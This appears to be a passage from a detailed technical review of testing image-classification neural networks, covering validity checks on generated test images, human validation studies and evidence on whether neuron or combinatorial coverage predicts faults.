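The result for DLFuzz is suspicious because that tool adds noise that people can hardly see. To test how much the result depends on the validator, Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. It separated digits from clothing as well as the autoencoder did, with an F-measure of 0.99. But it rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images, including those for the fourth network, where the autoencoder had rejected fewer than 1%. For DeepXplore, PixelCNN++ rejected fewer images than the autoencoder did. Two validators with equally good scores can therefore produce opposite results for the same tests. The 42% is best read as the share of images that one particular model classifies as unlike its training data.

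The same study measured how much coverage the rejected images produce. Here are some of the results for DeepXplore, in percent:

| Network | Neuron coverage, valid images | Neuron coverage, invalid images | Neuron coverage, all images | k-multisection, valid images | k-multisection, invalid images | k-multisection, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 38.5 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 11.3 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
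| LeNet-4 (digits) | 65.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 7.1 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 70.9 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 12.5 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
| ALL-CNN-A (house numbers) | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 30.7 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| VGG19 (house numbers) | 74.2 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 24.7 | 40.4 | 41.8 |

On the small digit networks, counting all images gives much higher coverage than counting only the valid ones. On the house-number networks, including the invalid images hardly changes plain neuron coverage but still raises k-multisection coverage by about half or more. DLFuzz's valid images, however, reach higher k-multisection coverage than its invalid ones on all eight networks.

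Part of the gap for DeepXplore probably comes from the number of images, since most of its digit images with a covered rectangle were invalid and a larger set tends to cover more neurons. Dola and colleagues compared the first 100 valid and first 100 invalid images for LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. The valid images covered 36 neurons, the invalid ones 35, and both together 42, so the invalid images covered six neurons that the valid ones missed. A second set of 100 valid images might also have added a few neurons, but the comparison didn't test this.

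Across all networks, generators and four coverage measures, invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of cases. A third of these cases involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid images and so could not have given any other result. Without DeepConcolic, the figure is about 59%, based on the paper's tables and including a few ties at zero. This still supports the main point that none of these coverage measures distinguishes usable images from unusable ones, so maximising coverage does not steer a search away from unusable ones.

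Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favoured familiar images as well as wrong predictions. With 200 seeds per dataset, this produced 5.6 times as many valid images for the digit networks and 1.6 times as many for the house-number networks. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. However, the same autoencoder guided the search and determined which images counted as valid. The images may have become easier for people to recognise, or they may only have scored better on this autoencoder.

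### Asking people

Riccio and Tonella tested the validators directly by showing the images to 220 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, which changes values inside a generative model. Each tool produced 100 images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus produced none for ImageNet because it has no suitable model for everyday photographs. The tested network misclassified every image, which was the aim of the search.

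All seeds for the two digit datasets showed a 5, and all ImageNet seeds showed a pizza. Two people looked at each image and either chose a label or said it did not belong to the domain. Every survey contained one very easy image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong. They also excluded images on which the two people disagreed about validity. The last column of the table shows the share of valid images that still had the seed's label.

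| Dataset | Generator | Valid for DAIV | Valid for SelfOracle | Valid for people | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
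| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

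(The paper is inconsistent about SelfOracle and DLFuzz on MNIST. It gives 85% here, but its comparison with people has SelfOracle accepting all 99 images.)

In the headline figures, automated validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Both figures match an unweighted average over the three datasets, in which the 20 ImageNet images per tool count as much as the 100 per tool from each of the other two. Weighting every image equally lowers the acceptance rate from 84% to 78%.

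The validators agreed with people 78% of the time. A rule that accepted every image would have agreed about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way, because people considered most of the images valid. The validators did worse because they rejected many valid images and caught few invalid ones. In the most extreme case, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people could read and accepted all 18 that they could not.

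DAIV and SelfOracle both rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, readable or not. Of the remaining images, people judged 65 invalid; DAIV rejected 10 of these and SelfOracle rejected none. Neither validator rejected any ImageNet images. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns to reconstruct almost any texture, so it also accepts images that combine familiar parts incoherently.

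These errors affect some generators more than others. The two validators accepted at least 97% of SINVAD's images on every dataset, probably because the model that generates those images has learned the same distribution as the validators. Using DAIV to compare CIT4DNN with DeepXplore would similarly favor CIT4DNN.

Label preservation is the bigger problem on the house numbers, where only 38% of the valid images kept the seed's label on average. SINVAD did worst, with 9%. If the seed is a 5, for example, SINVAD searches for an image that the network no longer classifies as a 5, and an easy way to find one is to turn the 5 into another digit. In nearly all of the resulting "failures", the oracle's expected label is wrong. An autoencoder would not detect this, because the new digit is as close to its training data as the old one.

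Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, because assessors disagree. The two assessors agreed about validity on 93% to 99% of the MNIST images, but only on 68% to 76% of the SVHN images. Leaving out the disputed images raises the generators' validity rates. DeepJanus's 61% on SVHN, for example, represents 46 valid images out of 100. If an image is valid only when people can label it confidently, one that two assessors disagree about is arguably invalid.

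DLFuzz did best overall when people judged the images. Its MNIST and ImageNet images stayed valid and kept their labels, but half of its valid SVHN images lost theirs. Riccio and Tonella note that the noise it adds would rarely occur in the field unless the camera malfunctioned, and they consider such tools more useful for testing security than ordinary operation. The study includes no steering network or combinatorial generator.

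### Thresholds from human recognition

Another approach is to measure where people stop recognising altered images and set the limit there. Hu and colleagues did this in 2022, and Ghobari and colleagues describe the method and reuse the data. Hu's team altered CIFAR-10 photographs, half of them of cars, using brightness, contrast, frost and JPEG compression. Online workers saw each image for at most 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car.

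The check calculates the visual information fidelity between the original and altered images, which measures how much of the original's information remains in the altered one. It rejects the altered image if the value is below a threshold. The threshold is the value that best reproduces human answers on a labelled sample, and once it is fixed, the check needs no human input.

This bases the limit on human ability, without using the tested network. But the measure compares the two images pixel by pixel, so it would probably penalise a small rotation that people hardly notice. The threshold is also specific to its task, because recognising a car at a glance needs much less detail than reading a lane's curvature. Ghobari and colleagues warn that such thresholds do not necessarily carry over to other datasets. The method also needs an original image for comparison, so it cannot be used with generators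 like CIT4DNN that start without one.

### Letting a classifier ask for help

Ghobari and colleagues combine many measures and call on a person only for difficult cases. Their tool, HiL-TV, describes each pair of original and altered image with 13 numbers, including visual information fidelity and an autoencoder's rebuilding error. It then works as follows:

1. A person labels a small share of the pairs as valid or invalid.
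2. A simple classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), learns from these labels.
3. The classifier judges the remaining pairs, and the tool accepts every judgement whose confidence is above a chosen limit.
4. The person labels a few of the pairs that are left, the classifier learns from the larger set, and the process repeats until no pairs remain.

The main test used 847 photographs of power-line equipment in South Korea. SmartInside AI, a company that detects defects in such equipment, wanted to know how its system would perform in Canadian weather. It used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images according to instructions, to add rain, fog and snow, each at three intensities.

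Two trained labellers looked for distortions, missing parts and invented objects, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% of images on which they disagreed. The company's experts then checked that each remaining image had neither lost nor gained defects, such as cracks in an insulator. An untrained online worker could not judge this form of label preservation. Only 54.2% of the final 6,493 images were valid, so checking was still necessary even with a much newer generative model than those in the earlier studies.

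HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy on these images when people labelled 19.5% of them, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On the car photographs from the 2022 experiment, people had to label 48.8% and 82.1% to reach the same accuracies. These accuracies somewhat overstate how well the classifier did, because they include the images that people labelled, and the experiment assumes that people are always right. On the images that the classifier judged, accuracy works out to about 95% and 98% for the first set, and about 92% and 94% for the car photographs.

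With the same amount of labelling, using all 13 measures was on average 4.6% more accurate than using visual information fidelity alone, and 15% more accurate than using the autoencoder alone. Asking for help during the process improved accuracy by another 7.5%. The classifier learns whatever the labellers mean by "valid". Here the labelling instructions also excluded unnatural lighting and extreme colours, so the tool partly checks for realism.

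### Pulling images towards the average

A generator can also try to avoid invalid images in the first place. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this with StyleGAN2, a generative model that builds each image from a latent code *w*. Before producing the image, they move the code towards the average code w̄:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

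Setting ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, while ψ = 0.6 keeps 60% of its distance from the average, which makes the image more typical. The search then mixes in features of another class until the tested classifier's prediction changes.

On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 such images (44%) without this step, 20 (80%) with it at ψ = 0.6, and 17 (68%) at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 52% without the step to 68% at ψ = 0.6. On FashionMNIST, people already accepted 92% without the step, which left little room for improvement.

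The MNIST result depends on a difference of nine images, as judged by two assessors who settled disagreements by discussion. If the step had no effect, a gap this large between two groups of 25 would arise about 2% of the time. But 0.6 was the best of five strengths, which makes a chance result more likely. The assessors were asked whether each image was a valid example of its original class, so the 80% reflects both validity and label preservation.

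The method is still partly circular, because Merabishvili and colleagues discard a starting image unless the tested classifier recognises it with enough confidence. This tends to remove images that already confuse the classifier before anyone sees them. An adaptive version recovers some of them by lowering the confidence threshold, ψ, step by step until the classifier accepts the image. On MNIST, it found 15 valid failures from 161 starting images, compared with 20 from 455 at a fixed threshold of 0.6.

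More typical images are also less varied. The average perceptual distance between the accepted MNIST images fell from 0.194 to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. A tester looking for unusual situations may not want to move every image towards the average.

### Rare but real conditions

The main objection to strict filters is that they remove the conditions in which a network is most likely to fail. If a steering network's training images contain no fog, an autoencoder trained on them will tend to reject foggy images, even when any driver could still follow the road. DeepTest takes the opposite approach and simulates rain and fog because these conditions were expected to cause failures.

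For some of these cases, Dola and colleagues reasonably suggest having a detector screen the network's inputs and return an error instead of a prediction when an input is unfamiliar. A network's accuracy is not guaranteed outside the distribution it learned from, so a wrong answer there reveals little about how well it learned. With this setup, the tester would test the network on the images that the detector accepts, and the detector on a much wider range.

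This works well for the completely black frame. Chandrasekaran and colleagues exclude it from their tests but say that testers still need to cover such scenes by other means. No steering angle is right for a black frame, but a test can usefully check whether the system reports the image as unusable. But the proposal depends on a reliable detector, and the autoencoder and PixelCNN++ gave opposite results for some of DLFuzz's images.

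A detector that rejects unfamiliar images works less well for images of fog that a person can drive through. If it rejects these images and the tester never examines them, the system may fail in fog without any failure being recorded. A check based on human recognition is better here because it keeps unfamiliar images that people can label.

Human recognition is also an imperfect criterion for validity, as one of the snow scenes from SmartInside AI shows. Ghobari and colleagues count the image as invalid because the white-out hides the equipment even from experts. The image cannot be used to measure how often the system finds a cracked insulator. But white-outs happen in Canada, and the image could still be used to check whether the system reports an undamaged insulator when none is visible.

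## Do tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Tests with higher neuron coverage find only slightly more faults, if any. Among equal-sized sets of ordinary test photographs, those with higher coverage reveal hardly any more distinct faults. With artificially altered images, higher coverage is associated with more failures in some networks and fewer in others. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared DeepTest with the pairwise images by neuron coverage alone, so their comparison is little evidence of which finds more faults.

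### The original case for coverage

In ordinary software, a test can't reveal a faulty line of code unless it runs that line. Neuron coverage extends this reasoning to neural networks by analogy. If a network behaves badly only when certain neurons are active, tests that never activate them will miss the problem. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still introduces coverage this way. The analogy is loose because one neuron contributes to many predictions, and activating it once leaves most of its effects untested. A network can also fail while using only neurons that earlier tests activated.

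Pei and colleagues argued that neuron coverage tracks the diversity of test images, because DeepXplore's coverage term moved digit images further from their seeds. That is evidence of how varied the images are, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they expose.

Tian and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the neuron coverage of their images and the steering angle the network predicted. A rank correlation is 1 if both quantities put the images in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. They took these results as a sign that coverage reflects differences in what the network does, although the correlation is very weak for two of the three networks.

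A correlation between neuron coverage and a network's output doesn't show that higher coverage finds more faults. Suppose a network correctly predicts steering angles of −10, 0 and 10 degrees for three road images, which activate 30%, 35% and 40% of its neurons. The correlation is 1, but the network has made no mistakes. If it instead predicted 0 degrees for all three, it would be wrong twice, and the correlation would be undefined because the output never changes. The correlation could also be close to 0 even if coverage closely followed the sharpness of the turn. This could happen if the network used more neurons for sharp turns in either direction than for straight roads, because the left and right turns would cancel out.

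In *From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle*, Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) also studied coverage together with output, examining how new images made with realistic transformations affected both in a driving network. Linking either one to faults also requires deciding which of the changed outputs are wrong.

*DeepHunter* (2018) provides more direct evidence that coverage-guided tests are useful. It trained several versions of each network, generated tests on one version, and used them to compare two others of known quality. The tests usually ranked the better version higher, so they carry information about quality. However, images made with the same transformations but without coverage guidance might rank the versions equally well.

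### What else changes when coverage rises

Test sets that differ in coverage usually differ in other ways too, and these can create a correlation with faults or hide one. One of them is size. Adding images can't lower a set's cumulative coverage or the number of faults it finds, so larger sets tend to have more of both. Here are four made-up test sets:

| Set | Images | Neuron coverage | Faults found |
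|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40% | 6 |
| B | 50 | 44% | 5 |
| C | 200 | 60% | 15 |
| D | 200 | 64% | 14 |

Across all four sets, the rank correlation between coverage and faults is 0.6. But in each pair of equal-sized sets, the one with higher coverage found fewer faults. The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference in size between the pairs.

Image distortion can have the same effect. A heavily distorted image may push neurons outside the range of values they took in training, which raises boundary coverage, and the network is also more likely to misclassify it. Coverage and failures then rise together because both depend on the distortion. Some of the extra failures may also come from images too distorted for anyone to label.

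Many studies use adversarial images, which contain a small change calculated to make the network fail. DeepGauge's developers found some evidence that adding such images to a test set raises most coverage measures. Every adversarial image that works also causes a failure, so test sets with more of them will tend to have both higher coverage and more failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies that found a positive correlation between coverage and failures when the tests included adversarial images, but no significant correlation for natural images alone.

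### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, kept the size of every test set at 100 images and raised coverage deliberately. They altered the images with two standard adversarial attacks, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Both use gradients to find a small change that makes the network fail. To each attack they added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over a layer's neurons. In the CW version, the search looks for the change δ to an image *x* that minimises

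$$c \cdot L(h(x+\delta),\,y) \;+\; \|\delta\| \;+\; w \sum_{l} div(out_l(x+\delta),\,U)$$

The first term is small when the network *h* no longer gives the correct answer *y*, and the second keeps the change small. The last term measures how far the activity in each targeted layer *l* is from a uniform distribution *U*. The weights *w* and *c* set the importance of spreading activity and of causing a failure, respectively.

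Harel-Canada and colleagues made 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images in total, by varying *w* from 0 to 100,000 and changing the attack settings and the targeted layers. They used four networks for MNIST digits, two for CIFAR-10 photographs and two steering networks for the Udacity data.

They count every wrong prediction as a defect, so they measure failures rather than faults. For the steering networks, they divide the range from −25 to +25 degrees into 25 intervals and compare intervals instead of angles. A shift from 0.9 to 1.1 degrees would count as a defect because it crosses an interval boundary, but a larger shift from −0.9 to 0.9 would not.

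Eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds give 64 correlations between coverage and the share of wrong predictions. Only two of them were strongly positive, and both came from the same network and attack. Another 33 were negative, and eight values are missing. Here are the correlations for five of the networks at a threshold of 0.2:

| Network | Task | Neurons | CW attack | PGD attack |
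|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | Digits | 478 | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| FCNet10 | Digits | 3,206 | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| ResNet-56 | Photographs | 532,490 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet-121 | Photographs | 563,210 | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| DAVE2 | Steering | 82,669 | −0.17 | −0.16 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues' results show an inconsistent relationship between coverage and failures, which is a weaker finding than their conclusion that increasing coverage is likely to harm defect detection. Many of the 33 negative correlations are close to 0, and of the 19 correlations that are at least 0.3 in size, ten are negative and nine are positive. A tester couldn't predict whether the correlation would be positive or negative for a new network.

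Another explanation for the negative results is that the coverage term and the attack share the same small allowed change to the image, so giving more weight to one leaves less of that change for the other. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average without the coverage term, 53% at *w* = 1 and 35% at *w* = 100,000. A search with an unrelated second goal, such as making the images bluer, would probably succeed less often too. Allowing larger changes to the image can instead increase the correlation, because it can raise both coverage and the number of failures.

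The coverage term also raised coverage only slightly on the larger networks. For ResNet-56, it raised coverage at a threshold of 0.2 from 26.9% to about 28.0% on average. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a generator doubled the coverage of such a network.

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured two further outcomes, one of which was naturalness. They scored it with a pretrained network, by comparing the altered images with real ones and by checking how recognisable and varied the altered images were to the network. Of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, only one was strongly positive, while 44 linked higher coverage to less natural images. This is their most consistent result, and it fits the earlier finding that invalid images can inflate coverage.

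The other outcome was balance, or how evenly the predictions were spread across classes. The score is 1 if a network assigns ten of 100 images to each of ten classes, and 0 if it assigns all 100 to one class. Three correlations between coverage and balance were strongly positive and 21 were negative. Some classes activate more neurons than others by default, so a search for coverage favours changes that lead to those classes. A test set made this way may repeat the same few mistakes.

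Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as a test generator's objective, though they don't claim that it is useless. A search that only maximises coverage can produce tests that are worse in other ways.

### Retraining on tests that add coverage

Developers can also use failed tests as training data. If tests that add coverage expose more important weaknesses, retraining on them should produce a better network. Yan and colleagues tested this in 2020, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended the experiment.

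The procedure splits the training images into batches. DeepHunter transforms the images in the first batch, and the researchers add to the training data the transformed images that the network misclassifies and that also increase coverage. They repeat this with each following batch, so each enlarged training set covers at least as many neurons as the one before. They retrain the network on each set and measure the quality of each retrained network, for example by how often it misclassifies adversarial images.

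None of the quality measures improved steadily as coverage rose, in either the original experiment or the repetition. Steady improvement is a demanding standard because training is partly random, so a network's quality can dip from one run to the next even if the general trend is upward.

Yang and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, retraining some networks on misclassified images that added coverage and others on misclassified images that did not. Because all the images were failures, this comparison separates the value of coverage from the value of finding a failure. The images that added coverage did not lead to significantly better networks on any of 11 quality measures. The *p*-values, which give the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if coverage made no difference, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. A small benefit may exist, but this experiment found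 no good evidence of one.

They also compared DeepHunter with PGD and a simpler gradient attack. The attacks caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter did (*p* < 0.001), as Yan and colleagues had found for PGD. This is unsurprising, because the attacks use gradients to search directly for misclassifications.

The two kinds of tool also found different failures. Retraining on images from the gradient attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter found, and it reduced accuracy on DeepHunter's images (*p* = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures the attacks found either. To test whether this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which the attacks can't do, Yang and colleagues restricted it to changes in pixel values, such as brightness, contrast and noise. Retraining on the attack images still didn't repair the failures it found.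 A tool may therefore expose faults that another tool misses, even if it finds fewer failures.

These experiments included VGG-16, which has 33.7 million parameters, and used satellite photographs as well as the usual small images. But they measured how well networks performed after retraining, which depends on much more than how many faults the tests found.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examines the robustness of the network itself, which is a separate matter from whether the tests find its faults. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlations between neuron coverage and one robustness score were between −0.16 and −0.29, so high coverage does not mean that the network is robust. The study also found that most coverage measures correlate with each other. If a test set scores higher on several of them, that is weaker evidence in its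 favour than higher scores on several independent measures would be.

### Counting faults instead of failures

The experiment by Aghababaeyan and colleagues comes closest to answering the question. They used unaltered photographs, kept the number of images fixed, and grouped failures that probably had the same cause.

They first collected all the training and test images that a network misclassified. They described each image with 512 numbers from a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, plus its correct and predicted classes. An algorithm then grouped similar images into clusters, and they counted each cluster as one fault, which gave 85 to 187 faults per network. They left out misclassified images that fitted no cluster, so rare faults aren't counted.

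To check these clusters, they retrained each of two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one of its clusters, then tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this for each network's ten largest clusters. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images, all of which the original networks had misclassified. On other clusters, the figures were 28% and 30%. Retraining alone would fix some mistakes, because two training runs rarely produce exactly the same ones, but the gap is large enough to suggest that images in the same cluster are usually misclassified for related reasons.

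For each of six combinations of network and dataset, Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). For each combination and size, they correlated the sets' coverage with the number of faults in them. The table lists how many of the 30 correlations per measure were positive and statistically significant.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations out of 30 |
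|---|---|
| Plain neuron coverage | 2 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 |
| Geometric diversity of the images | 30 |

Geometric diversity doesn't use the tested network. It measures how different the images in a set are from each other, using the features from VGG-16. If each row of a table *V* contains the features of one image, then

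$$GD = \det(V V^{T})$$

Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image's features were (0.9, 0.1), nearly the same as the first's, the diversity would drop to 0.01.

If coverage reflected the diversity of a test set, as Pei and colleagues argued, coverage measures should correlate with geometric diversity. Only 13 of 175 such correlations were positive and significant.

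The advantage of geometric diversity over coverage may be somewhat exaggerated, because geometric diversity is calculated from the same VGG-16 features that helped define the faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this problem by clustering all the test images, including those the network classified correctly. Test sets that contained more of these clusters did not contain significantly more faults. This is reassuring, but the check used cluster counts rather than geometric diversity itself. A fault definition that didn't use VGG-16 would be a better check.

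The results also depended on whether the study counted faults or failures. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of misclassified images and either coverage or diversity. A study that counted only failures could have concluded that neither measure was useful.

### What a missing correlation can hide

Two significant results out of 30 don't prove that the correlation is zero. With 60 test sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to count as significant. If the true correlation were 0.1, we would expect only about three of the 30 results to reach that threshold, close to the two observed.

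The individual figures suggest a weak positive link between neuron coverage and faults found. For plain neuron coverage, the correlation is positive in 16 of the 20 results for the two MNIST networks, the Fashion-MNIST network and the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network. The average correlation across all 20 is 0.09, compared with 0.31 for geometric diversity.

Random sets of the same size also tend to have similar coverage, which makes it hard to detect a correlation between coverage and the number of faults found. A generator that searches for coverage may produce sets with coverage far outside this range, and the experiment did not test such sets.

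The networks were also unusually inaccurate. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 classified only 85% and 88% of the digits correctly, while Yang and colleagues' versions of the same designs reached about 99%. Poorly trained networks produce many failures to cluster, but their faults may differ from those of a network that someone would use in practice.

Ordinary code coverage has a similar problem. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that an earlier study of conventional software found no correlation between code coverage and defect detection, although code coverage is still widely used. It is useful even without this correlation, because a programmer can read a line that no test has run and write a test for it. Knowing that a particular neuron was never active gives a tester much less help in writing a new test.

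### A repair and its problems

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), the measure without thresholds that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer. The covariance is far from 0 when two outputs vary a lot and rise and fall together or in opposite directions. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, a measure of how spread out its outputs are. For layers with *m*<sub>l</sub> neurons,

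$$NLC = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} |cov(n_i, n_j)|$$

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this is not a proper coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. For example, if two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a network with a single neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

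Yuan and colleagues deal with this by updating the score only when a test raises it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the pair with outputs of 10 and −10 comes first, NLC stays at 100 because the other pair would lower it. If the pair with 5 and −5 comes first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5. Plain neuron coverage has neither problem, because a neuron stays covered once a test has covered it.

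Kim and colleagues measured how much the order matters by shuffling the test images 20 times. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 1% to 4% below the highest for three network designs (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2). On ImageNet, a more complex dataset, the difference was 7% to 10% for the same designs. If two generators' scores differ by less than that, the order of their images could determine which one scores higher.

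The scores of different layers also have very different sizes. In these experiments, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so NLC hardly reflected what happened in the rest of the network. Adding up covariances loses information within a layer too. Kim and colleagues give two examples:

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

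The middle neuron varies together with each of the other two in the first matrix and is unrelated to both in the second. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC gives them the same score. The determinant, which Kim and colleagues suggest using instead, is 56 for the first and 48 for the second. It is slower to compute, and the score can still fall when tests are added. It would also be 0 for any layer with at least as many neurons as there are tests, so it would be unusable for small test sets on large networks.

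Yuan and colleagues supported NLC by checking whether it ranked test sets in the order they considered correct. For example, they assumed that 10,000 original photographs should score higher than 10,000 noisy copies of only 100 photographs. Kim and colleagues reply that there is no single correct ranking, because images that look alike to a person can produce very different activity in a network. They also found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen photographs produced nearly the same average pattern of activity as the full set. Treating similar averages as a sign of similar diversity is generous, since they can hide a lack of variety, and the original photographs do seem more useful for testing. But the example shows that the assumed ranking needs evidence.

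They raise a similar objection to Yuan and colleagues' assumption that sets of adversarial images should have higher coverage than ordinary test sets. A set of only unusual cases may cause many failures while leaving most normal situations untested, so it could reasonably score low on a good coverage measure.

### Search guide, stopping rule or score

Testers use coverage to guide a search, to decide when to stop testing, and to rank test sets or generators. The evidence differs for each use.

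When coverage guides the search, it only has to lead the generator towards images worth checking, because the oracle decides which ones reveal faults. Coverage could therefore help even if it is only weakly linked to faults, provided it takes little computation to measure. Guo and colleagues describe this link as an assumption behind coverage-guided testing and list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. The most direct test would be to run one generator with and without coverage feedback, using the same transformations and computing time. DeepXplore made a similar comparison on digits and found fewer disagreements with the coverage term than without it.

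NLC may guide test generation better than plain neuron coverage does. Yuan and colleagues tested how well it guided the creation of new images, and Kim and colleagues consider that part of the study well designed. They agree that NLC can be useful for guiding generators, with the reservation that it tends to fall when tests are added. The experiments described here offer little evidence that guidance by plain neuron coverage finds more faults than random choice.

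To serve as a stopping rule, a coverage measure would need a known maximum, and reaching it would have to mean that few faults remain. NLC has no maximum. Plain neuron coverage has one, but a generator can reach it too easily, as DeepXplore did within seconds on its driving networks. None of these studies estimates how many faults remain at a given level of coverage. Very low coverage might prompt a tester to look for missing kinds of images, but high coverage is not a good reason to stop testing.

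To rank generators, coverage has to predict which of two test sets contains more faults. With an average correlation of 0.09, it would do so barely better than chance. If coverage and fault counts both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the set with higher coverage would contain more faults in about 53% of pairs, ignoring ties. With the average correlation for geometric diversity, the figure would be about 60%.

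These percentages apply to random sets of photographs, so they don't transfer directly to the comparison between DeepTest and the pairwise images, where some differences in coverage were much larger. A larger difference could be more informative, but the pairwise images also contained several times as many transformations, and stronger distortion can raise coverage without exposing more faults.

Most networks in these experiments are fully connected or convolutional, and most work with small images. Kim and colleagues included ImageNet but examined how NLC behaves there, not whether higher coverage finds more faults. It is also unclear whether any of the results apply to transformers, which may need a different definition of coverage for the outputs of individual units.

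## Is combinatorial coverage a better yardstick than neuron coverage?

Combinatorial coverage is easier to act on than neuron coverage, but there is little evidence that it predicts faults in image-based networks any better. An uncovered combination often describes a missing kind of image, such as a tilted road in bright light, that a tester can then create. The coverage figure also stays the same when developers retrain the network, because it depends only on the tests.

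### From an image to a coverage figure

If the tester made the images by combining listed transformations, measuring *t*-way coverage only requires reading the list. Photographs and images from other generators have no such list. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, get around this with a variational autoencoder, the kind of model that CIT4DNN uses. The measurement has five steps:

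1. A filter removes images that look unlike the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining image into coordinates. The tester ignores any coordinate that hardly changes from image to image.
3. The program drops images whose coordinates lie too close to the centre of the latent space or too far from it.
4. It divides each coordinate into intervals of equal probability and records which interval each image falls in.
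5. It counts the *t*-way combinations of intervals that occur, and divides by the number that could occur.

With *k* coordinates and *p* intervals each, there are

$$\binom{k}{t}\, p^{\,t}$$

combinations, minus any that lie entirely outside the permitted distances.

Take two coordinates with four intervals each, A to D, cut at −0.67, 0 and 0.67 as before. The permitted distances are 0.10 to 3.26, which contain 99% of the probability. Six made-up test images give these results:

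| Image | Coordinates | Distance from centre | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.2, 0.3) | 1.24 | AC |
| 2 | (−0.9, 0.5) | 1.03 | AC |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.45 | CB |
| 4 | (1.5, 1.1) | 1.86 | DD |
| 5 | (2.9, −2.4) | 3.76 | none, too far out |
| 6, all black | not encoded | – | none, removed by the filter |

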